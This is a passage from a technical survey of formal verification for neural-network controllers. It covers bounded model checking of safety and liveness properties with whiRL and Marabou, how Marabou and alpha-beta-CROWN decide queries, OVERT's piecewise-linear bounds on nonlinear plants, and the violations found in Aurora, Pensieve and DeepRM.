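Everything here is linear except the three ReLUs and the "or" in the last line. Each ReLU is either off ($z_i \le 0$ and $y_i = 0$) or on ($z_i \ge 0$ and $y_i = z_i$), which makes eight combinations. Most of them are impossible:

- **Copy 1** can only be off, because being on requires $x_1 \ge 0.5$. So $y_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = x_1 + 0.3$, which lies in $[0.3, 0.5]$. This removes four of the eight combinations.
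- **Copy 2, off,** requires $x_2 \le 0.5$, which always holds. Then $y_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 0.3 = x_1 + 0.6$, which lies in $[0.6, 0.8]$.
- **Copy 2, on,** requires $x_2 \ge 0.5$, so $x_2$ is exactly 0.5 and $x_1$ exactly 0.2. Here $z_2 = 0$, so $y_2$ is again 0 and $x_3 = 0.8$, the same result as in the off case.
- **Copy 3** can only be on, because $x_3$ is at least 0.6. So $y_3 = 2x_3 - 1$, which lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$.

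It remains to find a bad state. The first two options in the last line fail, since $x_1 \le 0.2$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$. The third becomes $x_1 + 0.6 \ge 0.8$, so $x_1$ must be 0.2. The answer is SAT, and the solution is unique:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level $x_i$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ReLU input $z_i$ | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drained $y_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

A simulation that started from random levels between 0 and 0.2 would come very close to 0.8 but would almost certainly never reach it.

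Now suppose that only levels of 0.85 or more are bad. The third option becomes $x_1 + 0.6 \ge 0.85$, which would require $x_1 \ge 0.25$, so the answer for $k = 3$ is UNSAT. The answer is UNSAT for every $k$, because the tank starts well below 0.8 and no step from any state ends above 0.8. If the ReLU is off, then $x \le 0.5$ and the next level is $x + 0.3$, which is at most 0.8. If it is on, then $x \ge 0.5$ and the next level is $x + 0.3 - (2x - 1) = 1.3 - x$, which is also at most 0.8.

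### Raising the horizon

As in classical bounded model checking, the search starts with $k = 1$. After each UNSAT answer the tool adds one more copy of the network, until it finds a violation or runs out of time. For the tank this gives:

| $k$ | Possible values of $x_k$ | Bad if $x \ge 0.8$ | Bad if $x \ge 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[0, 0.2]$ | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| 2 | $[0.3, 0.5]$ | UNSAT | UNSAT |
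| 3 | $[0.6, 0.8]$ | SAT | UNSAT |
| 4 | $[0.5, 0.7]$ | SAT | UNSAT |
| 5 | $[0.6, 0.8]$ | SAT | UNSAT |

The ranges alternate from the third state on because the ReLU's input is then never negative. Each level is therefore 1.3 minus the previous one, so the level repeats every two steps.

If $k$ increases by one each time, the first counterexample found is the shortest, which makes it easier to understand. The query is also simpler. If horizon $k-1$ was UNSAT, none of the first $k-1$ states can be bad, so the long "or" shrinks to $B(x_k)$. A user who skips horizons can't make this simplification. At $k = 4$ the tank's last level is at most 0.7, so a query with only $B(x_4)$ would return UNSAT and miss the violation one step earlier.

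Kazak and colleagues noted in 2019 that the approach would benefit from a verifier that reuses its work on smaller values of $k$, but they knew of no such technique for neural networks.

With a limit of 0.85, the loop never ends by itself. The two-line argument above covers all horizons at once, but no single bounded query contains it. The second version of whiRL alternates bounded queries with attempts at such a proof, using k-induction. If time runs out after $k = 50$, the user knows that no run of up to 50 states is bad, but knows nothing about the 51st state. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019), for example, a bounded check of a neural controller for a pendulum computed the possible outputs one step at a time and found a counterexample at step 51, after about 30 minutes.

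### Cycles without a good state

An endless run without a good state fits into a query over $k$ states only if the run repeats.

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999), the paper that introduced bounded model checking, explains this with a three-bit register. Each step shifts the bits by one place and should fill the gap with a 0, so that the register is empty after three steps. A design error inserts a 1 instead. Three non-empty states in a row don't show that the register stays non-empty, since the fourth might be empty. But if the last state leads back to an earlier one, the run can repeat forever without the register emptying. The solver finds such a loop at 111, which is its own successor.

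whiRL's liveness query expresses the same idea, with a predicate $G(x)$ for good states:

$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_k.\;\; I(x_1) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \neg G(x_i) \,\wedge\, \bigvee_{i=1}^{k-1} (x_k = x_i)$$

The first two parts are the same as in the safety query. The third part requires all $k$ states to lack the good property, whereas the safety query needed only one bad state. The last part creates a loop by requiring the final state to equal an earlier one. The 1999 paper instead requires a transition from the last state back to an earlier one, which saves one state. In whiRL's version, a cycle of two states needs $k = 3$ because the first state appears twice.

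The tank has such cycles. Suppose the controller should eventually bring the level near 0.65, where the tank drains exactly as much as flows in, and let $G(x)$ be $0.55 \le x \le 0.75$. With $k = 3$ the query is UNSAT, because the third level is always higher than the first two. With $k = 4$ the only solution is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, where the fourth level equals the second. With $k = 5$ every run that starts above 0.15 is a solution, because the fifth level always equals the third. In each of these runs the drain reacts too strongly, so the level swings from one side of the target range to the other forever.

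If a cycle exists at some $k$, it also exists at every larger $k$, because the run can follow the loop for another step. A user can therefore skip a few horizons without missing a cycle.

A robot can get stuck in the same way. Amir and colleagues show a simulated Turtlebot that turns right, then left, then right again, without approaching its target. After the second turn the robot has its original heading and therefore the same sensor readings, so $x_3 = x_1$ in the formula. Since the network is deterministic, it outputs the same action again. When they placed the robot in an almost identical scene with one more obstacle, 30° to its left, the network's input changed enough for the robot to escape the loop and reach the target.

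The formula depends on what "eventually" means. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) counts a liveness property as satisfied if every infinite run contains a good state. whiRL's query matches this definition because $\neg G$ applies to all $k$ states, including those before the loop. Amir and colleagues' paper on whiRL's second version uses a stricter definition, under which good states must keep occurring. A run that passes through one good state and then loops forever through bad states violates the stricter definition, but the query above does not count it as a counterexample. To find such runs, $\neg G$ should apply only to the states inside the loop. For Aurora, both definitions give the same result, because every state is initial and the run can start inside the loop.

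Reinfier's example script for liveness contains nearly the opposite condition. It requires the last state to differ from all earlier ones, then checks whether any state in the run is good. Taken literally, this excludes the cycles that whiRL looks for, including the tank's. The check instead finds long runs without a good state, which may or may not reach one later.

### Countdowns and bounded liveness

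Pensieve's count of remaining video segments prevents any state from recurring. The condition $x_k = x_i$ therefore can't hold, and the cycle query is UNSAT for every $k$, whatever the network outputs.

It doesn't help to leave the count out of the comparison. The network takes the count as an input, so it may act differently the second time round, and two states that agree in everything else need not lead to the same future. A video also ends at some point, so Pensieve has no endless runs and, strictly speaking, cannot violate a liveness property at all. What users would object to is a long stretch of bad picture quality. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore replace the loop with a time limit and call the result bounded liveness:

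$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_k.\;\; I(x_1) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=l}^{k} \neg G(x_i)$$

The run only has to contain no good state from position $l$ to position $k$. It no longer has to return to an earlier state. The states before $l$ are a grace period, which is useful when the system can't be in a good state right after it starts.

Suppose the tank's controller also received, but did not use, a count that starts at 10 and falls by one per step. The cycle query would then be UNSAT for every $k$, although the water still swings up and down. The bounded query with $l = 3$ and $k = 6$ finds the problem. One solution has the levels 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, the last four of which lie outside the target range.

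A SAT answer proves only that the controller can miss the deadline, since state $k+1$ might be good. The user has to choose $l$ and $k$ so that a stretch of this length without a good state is already a fault. For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues checked complete short videos, so the player had no later state in which to recover.

Raising $k$ has opposite effects on the safety and bounded liveness queries. In the safety query, a larger $k$ adds positions where a bad state can occur, so UNSAT can turn into SAT. In the bounded liveness query with a fixed $l$, a larger $k$ adds another state that must not be good, so SAT can turn into UNSAT, and the query then stays UNSAT for every larger $k$. If the liveness query is UNSAT at $k = 6$, every run that reaches position 6 has a good state between positions $l$ and 6.

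### Violations that never repeat

In a system with finitely many states, an endless run must return to some state, so if a liveness violation exists, the cycle query finds one at some $k$. This argument fails for neural controllers, whose states usually contain real numbers. Eliyahu and colleagues mention in a footnote that an endless run without good states may never repeat a state, and that bounded model checking cannot detect such a violation.

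A second tank shows how easily this happens. It has no inflow, and its controller drains half of the water at each step:

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad x' = x - 0.5\,N(x), \qquad x_1 = 1$$

The requirement is that the tank eventually empties, so the only good state is $x = 0$. The level starts at 1 and halves at each step, so it never reaches 0 and the requirement fails. But because the level always falls, no state repeats, and the cycle query is UNSAT for every $k$.

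If every state has a successor, a safety property holds when its query is UNSAT for every $k$, because any violation would appear at some finite horizon. A liveness property would not be proved even if its query were UNSAT at every horizon. The bounded liveness query is more informative for this tank because it returns SAT for every $k$, which means that the tank misses every deadline.

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2025) present a partial remedy for general infinite-state systems in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*. Their tool sorts the states into finitely many groups and searches for cycles among them. Some of these cycles are not real. For example, a program may appear to loop forever although a counter runs down and must eventually stop it. The tool looks for such a quantity and uses it to exclude the false cycle. If no cycle remains, the liveness property holds for all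 runs, including those that never repeat. The tool solved 613 of 835 benchmark problems, drawn from sources such as real-time systems and ordinary programs. It reports a violation only when it finds a run that returns to an earlier state, and Cimatti and colleagues acknowledge that it runs forever on systems whose only violations never repeat, as in the second tank.

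## How Marabou decides a query and which loops it can express

Safety, liveness and bounded liveness queries all reach Marabou in the same form, as a list of constraints over real variables. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, sets out this form in a workshop tutorial. With every variable collected in one vector $V$, a query consists of

$$AV = 0, \qquad l \le V \le u, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)$$

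Here $A$ is a matrix of coefficients, $l$ and $u$ are lists of lower and upper bounds, and $b_i$ and $f_i$ are the values of hidden neuron $i$ before and after its activation function. $V$ therefore includes the hidden neurons' values as well as the network's inputs and outputs, and a query with $k$ copies of the network has $k$ sets of neuron variables. Each constant also needs its own variable. The tank's inflow, for example, becomes a variable whose lower and upper bounds are both 0.3.

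### Solving, checking and splitting

Without the ReLUs, this would be a routine problem for the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex either finds values that satisfy all the equations and bounds or proves that there are none. Marabou therefore begins by loosening the ReLUs. If a neuron's input $b$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, three inequalities take the place of $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$:

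$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(b-l)$$

Together they describe a triangle that contains every pair $(b, f)$ the neuron can produce, and many that it can't. Marabou then repeats three steps:

1. Simplex looks for a solution to the loosened problem. If there is none, the exact problem has none either.
2. If there is a solution, Marabou checks whether it satisfies every ReLU exactly. If it does, the answer is SAT.
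3. If it doesn't, Marabou picks a ReLU and creates two smaller problems, one with the ReLU off ($b \le 0$, $f = 0$) and one with it on ($b \ge 0$, $f = b$). It then starts again on each.

The splits form a tree, and the answer is UNSAT once every branch has ended in a contradiction.

Bollig's small network, which computes the larger of its two inputs, shows why a split can be necessary. Its output is $y = h_1 + x_2$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose we ask whether $y$ can reach 1.1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The input of the ReLU lies between $-1$ and 1, so the triangle allows any $h_1$ up to $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. Simplex may return $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $h_1 = 0.5$, which gives $y = 1.5$. The real network outputs 1 there, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. After the split, the "off" case gives $y = x_2 \le 1$ and the "on" case gives $y = x_1 \le 1$. Both contradict $y \ge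 1.1$, so the answer is UNSAT.

Changing the matrix $A$ at a split could be slow, because simplex would have to rebuild its working table. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the current version avoids this. Before the search begins, Marabou adds a variable $a = f - b$ with $a \ge 0$ for each ReLU. It can then switch the ReLU on by setting the upper bound of $a$ to 0, or off by setting the upper bound of $f$ to 0. The equations stay the same throughout the search, which cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half.

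### Tightening the bounds

A ReLU needs no split if the sign of its input is known, so Marabou spends much of its effort narrowing the bounds. In the example above, if $y \ge 1.1$ and $x_2 \le 1$, then $h_1 \ge 0.1$, so the ReLU is on and needs no split. Marabou's preprocessor makes such deductions repeatedly across all constraints before the search starts. It also merges variables that must be equal, such as the overlapping entries of sliding windows.

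How much the bounds achieve depends on how the tool computes them. Suppose the tank starts at any level between 0.3 and 0.7. The controller drains $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)$, which lies between 0 and 0.4, and the next level is $x_2 = x_1 + 0.3 - y_1$. Interval arithmetic combines the worst values of $x_1$ and $y_1$:

$$0.3 + 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.2 \;\le\; x_2 \;\le\; 0.7 + 0.3 - 0 = 1.0$$

The true range is only 0.6 to 0.8. The interval is too wide because it pairs the lowest level with the largest drain, although the controller drains nothing at low levels.

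Marabou's default analysis, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, keeps the connection by bounding $y_1$ with straight lines in $x_1$. The upper edge of the triangle is $y_1 \le x_1 - 0.3$, so $x_2 \ge 0.6$, which is exact. From below, every line $y_1 \ge \alpha(2x_1 - 1)$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ is valid, but the choice of slope matters. Both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ give $x_2 \le 1.0$, while $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the exact bound $x_2 \le 0.8$. With a safety limit of 0.85, a poor slope leaves the question open and a good one settles it. (Simplex would settle it in either case, because it uses $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_1 \ge 2x_1 - 1$ together.)

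Marabou repeats this analysis after every split. The analysis requires the order in which the layers connect, which Marabou tries to infer from the constraints. According to Wu and colleagues, this also works for unrolled queries like those for the Turtlebot. In these queries, the $k$ copies and the transitions between them form one long network from the first state to the last, so a bound on the initial state propagates through the whole run.

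### Searching for a violation

At each point in the tree, Marabou also searches directly for a solution. It measures how badly the current values break the ReLUs, then tries to bring the total to zero. The triangle already guarantees $f \ge 0$ and $f \ge b$, so a ReLU holds exactly when $f = 0$ or $f = b$. We can therefore write the total violation as

$$\sum_i \min(f_i,\; f_i - b_i)$$

This function has many local minima. But if we choose one of the two terms for each ReLU, the sum becomes linear and a linear solver can minimise it. The DeepSoI procedure, named after the older "sum of infeasibilities" method, chooses a term for each ReLU, minimises the resulting sum, and then changes some of the choices at random.

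One query for Bollig's network is whether $y$ can reach 0.9. At the starting point $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $h_1 = 0.5$, the violation is 0.5. Minimising $h_1$ brings the violation to 0 and keeps $y \ge 0.9$, since $x_2 = 1$ is enough by itself, so Marabou returns SAT without a split. If the target is 1.1, the violation never falls below 0.1, whichever term Marabou minimises. In a larger network, a positive total violation doesn't prove UNSAT, because the random search might have missed the right choice of terms. Marabou then splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most.

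Wu and colleagues report that most SAT answers to the Turtlebot's loop queries took less than a second, while most UNSAT answers took between 20 seconds and 14 minutes. An early version of Marabou reached its one-hour limit without an answer on several of the UNSAT queries.

### Dividing the work

In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides a query into independent parts for several processor cores to solve. If a core can't solve its part within a time limit, Marabou divides that part again and allows more time for each new piece. By default, it divides the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on ReLUs. The Turtlebot's network has nine inputs, so each core can search for endless loops in its own region of starting positions. An eight-state Aurora run has 51 free inputs, so Marabou would split on ReLUs by default. A second mode gives every core the whole query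 with a different random seed, which can help because DeepSoI depends on chance.

### Two other ways to decide the same query

A mixed-integer program leaves the splitting to a general optimisation solver. For each undecided ReLU it adds a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le u\,\delta, \qquad f \le b - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

The third inequality forces $f = 0$ when $\delta = 0$, and the fourth forces $f = b$ when $\delta = 1$. The encoding is exact, but the solver's relaxation is loose when $l$ and $u$ are far apart, so it has to try more combinations. After tightening the bounds, Marabou can pass a query in this form to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Wu and colleagues offer this option because each method is fast on some queries where the other is slow.

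Alpha-beta-CROWN relies much more heavily on bounds. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains, the verifier tries to prove that $F(x) > 0$ for every $x in a box, where each input has a fixed range. It computes a linear function that lies below $F$ everywhere in the box, and if the minimum of that function is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tries again on each half, because the linear function fits $F$ more closely on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

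This is slow on Bollig's network near the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where a square box with sides of length $s$ gives the bound $y \le 1 + s/2$. Proving $y < 1.1$ there requires $s < 0.2$, so the tool has to halve the sides three times. It can never prove $y \le 1$ this way, because the bound stays above 1 for every box size. Splitting the ReLU settles both questions with two cases, and alpha-beta-CROWN can split ReLUs too. The "beta" in its name refers to these splits, and the "alpha" refers to the adjustable slope in the tank example.

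### Loops that fit exactly

Eliyahu and colleagues advise users to write $I$, $T$ and $B$ with linear and piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or" and "not", because almost all verifiers were limited to these. Marabou 2.0 accepts more kinds of constraint, but it doesn't treat them all alike:

| Constraint | How Marabou 2.0 handles it | Possible use in a control loop |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max | Exact search | The network, thresholds |
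| Absolute value, sign | Exact search | Distances, on-off switches |
| Clip, round | Exact search | A valve with limits, digital readings |
| Disjunction ("or") | Exact search | Different rules for different actions |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Bounds, with stepwise refinement | Smooth activation functions |
| Softmax, product of two variables | Bounds only | Probabilities, speed times time |

Disjunctions are the most useful of these for a transition relation. Reinfier's introductory example, whose inputs rise or fall by at most 0.5 depending on the sign of the output, becomes

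$$\big(y \ge 0 \wedge x \le x' \le x + 0.5\big) \;\vee\; \big(y \le 0 \wedge x - 0.5 \le x' \le x\big)$$

Each bracket is a list of linear constraints. At $y = 0$ the model allows both responses, which is a harmless over-approximation. A disjunction can also restrict a variable to discrete values, so the state can include switches and operating modes. Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* shows how to require each input to be 0 or 1.

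A plant that looks nonlinear may still fit. In the noisy maze of Zhou and Tripakis, the object moves by $0.1\,c\,a$, where $a$ is the network's output and $c$ is any number between 0.5 and 1. This is a product of two variables, but $c$ appears nowhere else in the equation for $x'$, so we can remove it:

$$\big(a \ge 0 \wedge 0.05a \le x' - x \le 0.1a\big) \;\vee\; \big(a \le 0 \wedge 0.1a \le x' - x \le 0.05a\big)$$

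This is exact for movement in one direction. The maze has two directions, and the same $c$ applies to both. Rewriting each equation separately loses that connection, so the model allows some slightly bent paths that the real object can't take.

### The dispute over x' = x + 0.1a

Researchers disagree about whether Marabou can express even the maze without noise. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Marabou accepts conditions that link a network's input and output, but in 2023 Zhou and Tripakis cited it among the verifiers that could not handle $x' = x + 0.1a$.

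As far as Marabou is concerned, Eliyahu and colleagues are right. In Isac's form of a query, an equation can combine any variables in $V$, whether they belong to the input, the output or a hidden layer. The documentation of Marabou's Python interface describes a function that takes a list of variables, a list of coefficients and a constant, so the transition takes one line:

```
network.addEquality([x_next, x, a], [1, -1, -0.1], 0)
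```

whiRL relied on such constraints for its case studies, and Wu and colleagues describe the Turtlebot's transitions as constraints on the current state, the action and the next state.

Zhou and Tripakis name only one verifier they tested, beta-CROWN, which is part of alpha-beta-CROWN. Their claim is correct for a tool that accepts only a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. They also tried to build the plant into the network, but found that verifiers typically didn't support operations such as adding the network's input to its output.

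They don't report a run with Marabou, so we don't know whether it would have solved their problems in a reasonable time. Their largest controllers had two layers of 1,024 neurons. The general solver Z3, which can express the whole problem, timed out after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer.

The standard format, VNN-LIB, adds to the confusion. Version 1.0 has variables for one network's input and output, and arithmetic to combine them, but Roy and colleagues point out that it never had a formal syntax. Solvers therefore implemented variants that were incompatible with each other, and whether a mixed condition worked depended on the solver. The grammar of version 2.0 clearly allows it. If `S1` and `A1` are the input and output of one copy of the network, and `S2` is the input of the next, the transition for the first coordinate is

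```
(assert (== S2[0] (+ S1[0] (* 0.1 A1[0]))))
```

Alpha-beta-CROWN still accepts only boxes as input domains, but by 2026 this no longer excludes the maze. The user writes the plant and the controller as one program, and the next state becomes an output of that program. The first code example in the control tutorial computes $x + 0.1\,N(x)$, which is the very operation that Zhou and Tripakis found missing. (In the example, $N$ is a learned model of the plant, but the arithmetic is the same.)

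| Interface | Several copies of the network | $x' = x + 0.1a$ | Products of variables | Sines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Yes | Linear equation | Bounds only | No |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | Merged into one file | Depends on the solver | Depends on the solver | Only inside the network file |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Yes | Assertion | Assertion | Only inside the network file |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Inside the program | Inside the program | Bounds and branching | Bounds and branching |

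The rows for VNN-LIB show what a user can write down. A particular solver may still be unable to decide the query.

The box restriction on inputs also applies to the initial states, so if $I$ is a circle or a triangle, the user has to enclose it in a box and change the requirement to "either $x_1$ is outside $I$, or the run is safe". The control tutorial does the same for stability proofs, which hold only inside a curved region.

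### OVERT: straight lines around a curved plant

Many physical plants contain functions that no piecewise-linear constraint can reproduce, such as the sines and cosines of the cart-pole. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) encloses each such function between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. The result is an over-approximation, so UNSAT carries over to the original plant. A proof does not carry over when the plant is replaced by a ReLU network trained to imitate it, a common shortcut, because the network can err in either direction.

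OVERT first breaks the plant's equation into small steps, each with its own variable. One of the paper's examples is $\sin(x^2 + y - \log z)$, where all three variables lie between 1 and 2. It becomes

$$v_1 = x^2, \qquad v_2 = \log z, \qquad v_3 = v_1 + y - v_2, \qquad v_4 = \sin v_3$$

The equation for $v_3$ is linear and stays as it is. The others are functions of one variable, so OVERT only has to put linear bounds on curves, not on surfaces. It needs the range of each variable to compute these bounds. Here $v_1$ runs from 1 to 4 and $v_2$ from 0 to 0.69, so the bounds on the sine must hold from 1.31 to 6.

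Products of two variables don't fit this scheme directly, so OVERT rewrites $xy$ as $\exp(\log x + \log y)$, after shifting both variables so that the logarithms are defined. This replaces one product with three curves, each with its own error.

To see what the bounds look like, take $v = \sin x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, where the curve bends downwards. (OVERT chooses its pieces so as to make the bounds as tight as possible. The ones below are simpler.) Tangents to the curve lie above it, and chords between points on it lie below. With tangents at 0, $\pi/4$ and $\pi/2$, and chords between the same three points, we get

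$$v \le \min(x,\;\; 0.707x + 0.152,\;\; 1), \qquad v \ge \min(0.900x,\;\; 0.373x + 0.414)$$

At $x = 1$ the true value is 0.841, and the bounds give a range of 0.787 to 0.859. Neither bound is more than about 0.07 from the curve anywhere on the interval. A single chord from 0 to $\pi/2$ would be off by up to 0.21, and four chords would be off by less than 0.02. Doubling the number of pieces usually divides the error by about four.

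The extra pieces add more work for the solver in one bound than in the other. The upper bound requires $v$ to be below all three lines, which is three linear inequalities. The lower bound requires $v$ to be above at least one of two lines. This is an "or", so the solver may have to split on it as it does on a ReLU. Where the sine bends upwards, the upper bound is the "or" instead. More pieces therefore give fewer false alarms but more cases, and every step of the run adds a new set of cases.

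The error also adds up over time. Suppose a pendulum's speed changes by $0.1\sin x$ at each step. With the bounds above, the model's speed can drift from the real one by up to 0.007 per step, or 0.14 after 20 steps, not counting the further error when a wrong speed leads to a wrong angle and action. A SAT answer may be caused only by this drift, so the user has to check it against the real equations.

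The rewriting makes the whole loop piecewise linear, so many ReLU verifiers could handle it. Sidrane and colleagues unroll the loop and solve it as a mixed-integer program with Gurobi. They report that OVERT compares well with earlier methods in running time and tightness on several classical control benchmarks.

### Marabou's own nonlinear constraints

Marabou 2.0 can refine its approximations of sigmoid and tanh. It first solves the query with straight-line bounds on these functions. If the solution doesn't lie on the true curve, it adds lines that exclude that solution and solves again. This helps mostly with the controller, because some networks use these functions in place of ReLUs. It helps less with the plant, because the refinement covers no other functions and Marabou has no constraint for sines.

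Marabou constrains the product of two variables only with fixed bounds, which loosens the problem. It can still prove UNSAT, because if the loosened problem has no solution, neither does the exact one. But a solution to the loosened problem may give the product a value that doesn't match its two factors, and Marabou has no exact search or refinement to correct this.

Even so, a single query could now in principle replace the 160 that Kazak and colleagues ran for each Pensieve property, and an UNSAT answer would prove the property. Whether the bounds are tight enough depends on how widely download time and throughput vary.

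### The plant as a computation graph

Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts the plant as ordinary code in PyTorch, the library many researchers use to train their networks. The tool reads the code as a computation graph, a chain of simple operations that each pass their result to the next, and treats the controller's operations and the plant's the same way. It only needs a rule for enclosing each operation between two linear functions, and it has such rules for sines, cosines, tangents, exponentials, logarithms, powers, products and quotients, among others. The cart-pole equations that Scheibler and colleagues struggled with in 2015 consist of operations on this list.

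A disturbance becomes an extra input with its own range. A loop of $k$ steps is a program that calls the controller and the plant $k$ times, with the initial state and the disturbances as its only inputs. A program can also express a sliding window by dropping the oldest entry and appending a new one. Discrete actions are harder to express, because the published list of operations, which is incomplete, includes the maximum but not argmax. One workaround is to fix the sequence of actions in advance, as Amir and colleagues did for the Turtlebot, and add the condition that the network chooses that sequence.

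The enclosures are coarser than OVERT's because they use only one line above the curve and one below. For the sine between 0 and $\pi/2$, the lower line is the single chord, which has an error of 0.21. The tool reduces this error by splitting the input box. After one split at $\pi/4$, the errors are 0.03 on the left and 0.07 on the right, the same as with OVERT's two chords.

For a product $w = ca$, the tool uses four inequalities known as the McCormick envelope. In the noisy maze, if $c$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $a$ between $-1$ and 1, they are

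$$w \ge 0.5a - c + 0.5, \qquad w \ge a + c - 1, \qquad w \le a - c + 1, \qquad w \le 0.5a + c - 0.5$$

At $a = 0$ the true product is 0, but with $c = 0.75$ the inequalities allow anything from $-0.25$ to 0.25. The modelled object can therefore move by 0.025 in one step even when the controller commands no movement. The problem disappears if the tool considers positive and negative $a$ separately. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the new inequalities allow exactly the values from $0.5a$ to $a$, as in the hand-written version above.

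But alpha-beta-CROWN can only cut the ranges of the program's inputs in this way, and $a$ is computed by the network. To separate positive from negative $a$, it has to cut the set of initial positions into boxes small enough that the network's output has the same sign throughout each one. This is often feasible with two or three inputs. Halving each of Aurora's 51 free inputs would produce more than $10^{15}$ boxes, so the tool has to cut selectively. It usually cuts the input that most affects the bound.

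Loose bounds affect alpha-beta-CROWN differently than OVERT. Alpha-beta-CROWN looks for counterexamples by running the program itself, using an optimisation method to move the inputs towards a violation. Any run it finds therefore follows the plant's equations as written, apart from rounding errors. If the bounds are too loose, the tool keeps cutting boxes until its time limit and then returns "unknown", without a proof or a counterexample.

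## What the checks found in three learned controllers

In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues ran whiRL on the congestion controller Aurora, the video streamer Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM. They wrote ten requirements, most of them obvious to a network engineer. Six failed, one held, and for the other three whiRL found no violation within the horizons it could check.

### Small networks with readable inputs

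Eliyahu and colleagues chose these systems partly because their networks are small. Of the thirteen learned controllers for computer systems they list, nine have fewer than 400 neurons. DeepRM has 20, Aurora 48 and Pensieve 384. The networks can be this small because engineers have already picked out the useful information. Aurora receives a precomputed delay ratio, whereas an image-recognition network receives raw pixels and needs many layers to extract useful information from them.

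Such inputs also make requirements easy to write. "No packets were lost recently" is ten equations, one for each of Aurora's last ten sending ratios, whereas nobody knows a comparable formula over pixels for "a pedestrian is about to cross". Because many inputs are histories, much of the transition relation just shifts a sliding window.

### Changes made for the verifier

The group modified all three systems before verifying them. Aurora's neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, which Marabou did not support at the time, so the group replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The new version earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM output a probability for each action, and the group trained versions that always take the most probable one. Pensieve's download times and throughputs depend on each other nonlinearly, so the group fixed the value of one of them in each query.

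The verdicts therefore apply to these variants, and removing the randomness can change what a controller does. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska give an example in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. They encoded Pensieve as a mixed-integer program and searched for inputs that make 1,200 kilobits per second, one of its six options, the most probable choice. No such input exists when the last four throughput measurements are all 1,200. Their introduction makes this claim for all inputs, but the result they report has this condition. The original Pensieve occasionally picks that option because it chooses at random, but a version that always takes the most probable option would never pick it under this condition.

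### The ten requirements

Eliyahu and colleagues used a single thread of a 2.5 GHz processor.

| System | Requirement | Horizon | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | $k \le 10$ | No violation found | Seconds |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | $k = 2$ | Violated | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | $k = 1$ | Violated | Seconds |
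| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | $k \le 8$ | No violation found | Seconds to hours |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: eventually leave the lowest resolution | $k = 2$ to $8$ | Violated at every $k$ | Seconds to an hour |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually choose the lowest resolution | $k = 2$ to $8$ | No violation found | Seconds to an hour |
| DeepRM | Half-empty cluster, five small jobs: start one | $k = 1$ | Proved (see below) | Seconds |
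| DeepRM | Empty cluster, one large job: start it | $k = 1$ | Violated (see below) | Seconds |
| DeepRM | Full cluster, five small jobs: wait | $k = 1$ | Violated | Seconds |
| DeepRM | Full cluster, five large jobs: wait | $k = 1$ | Violated | Seconds |

### Aurora: slowing down on an empty link

For Aurora, "excellent conditions" means that the ten latency gradients are between −0.01 and 0.01, the ten latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01, and the ten sending ratios are exactly 1. "Heavy loss" uses the same latency ranges, but every sending ratio is at least 2, so at least half of the packets are lost. Low delay and heavy loss occur together on links with small buffers, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them.

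In excellent conditions, the network can keep lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum, and then stay there. whiRL found this at $k = 2$. Read literally, the loop condition at that horizon is $x_2 = x_1$. Each history shifts by one place per step, so all ten entries of a history must then be equal. The network receives the same good measurements at every step and outputs a negative number every time. The state repeats even though the sending rate keeps falling, because the rate is not an input.

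This counterexample is more believable than most, because a sender that slows down on an uncongested link would keep measuring low delay and no loss. Other violating runs could easily depend on measurements that no real link would produce, since the model lets the newest measurements take almost any value.

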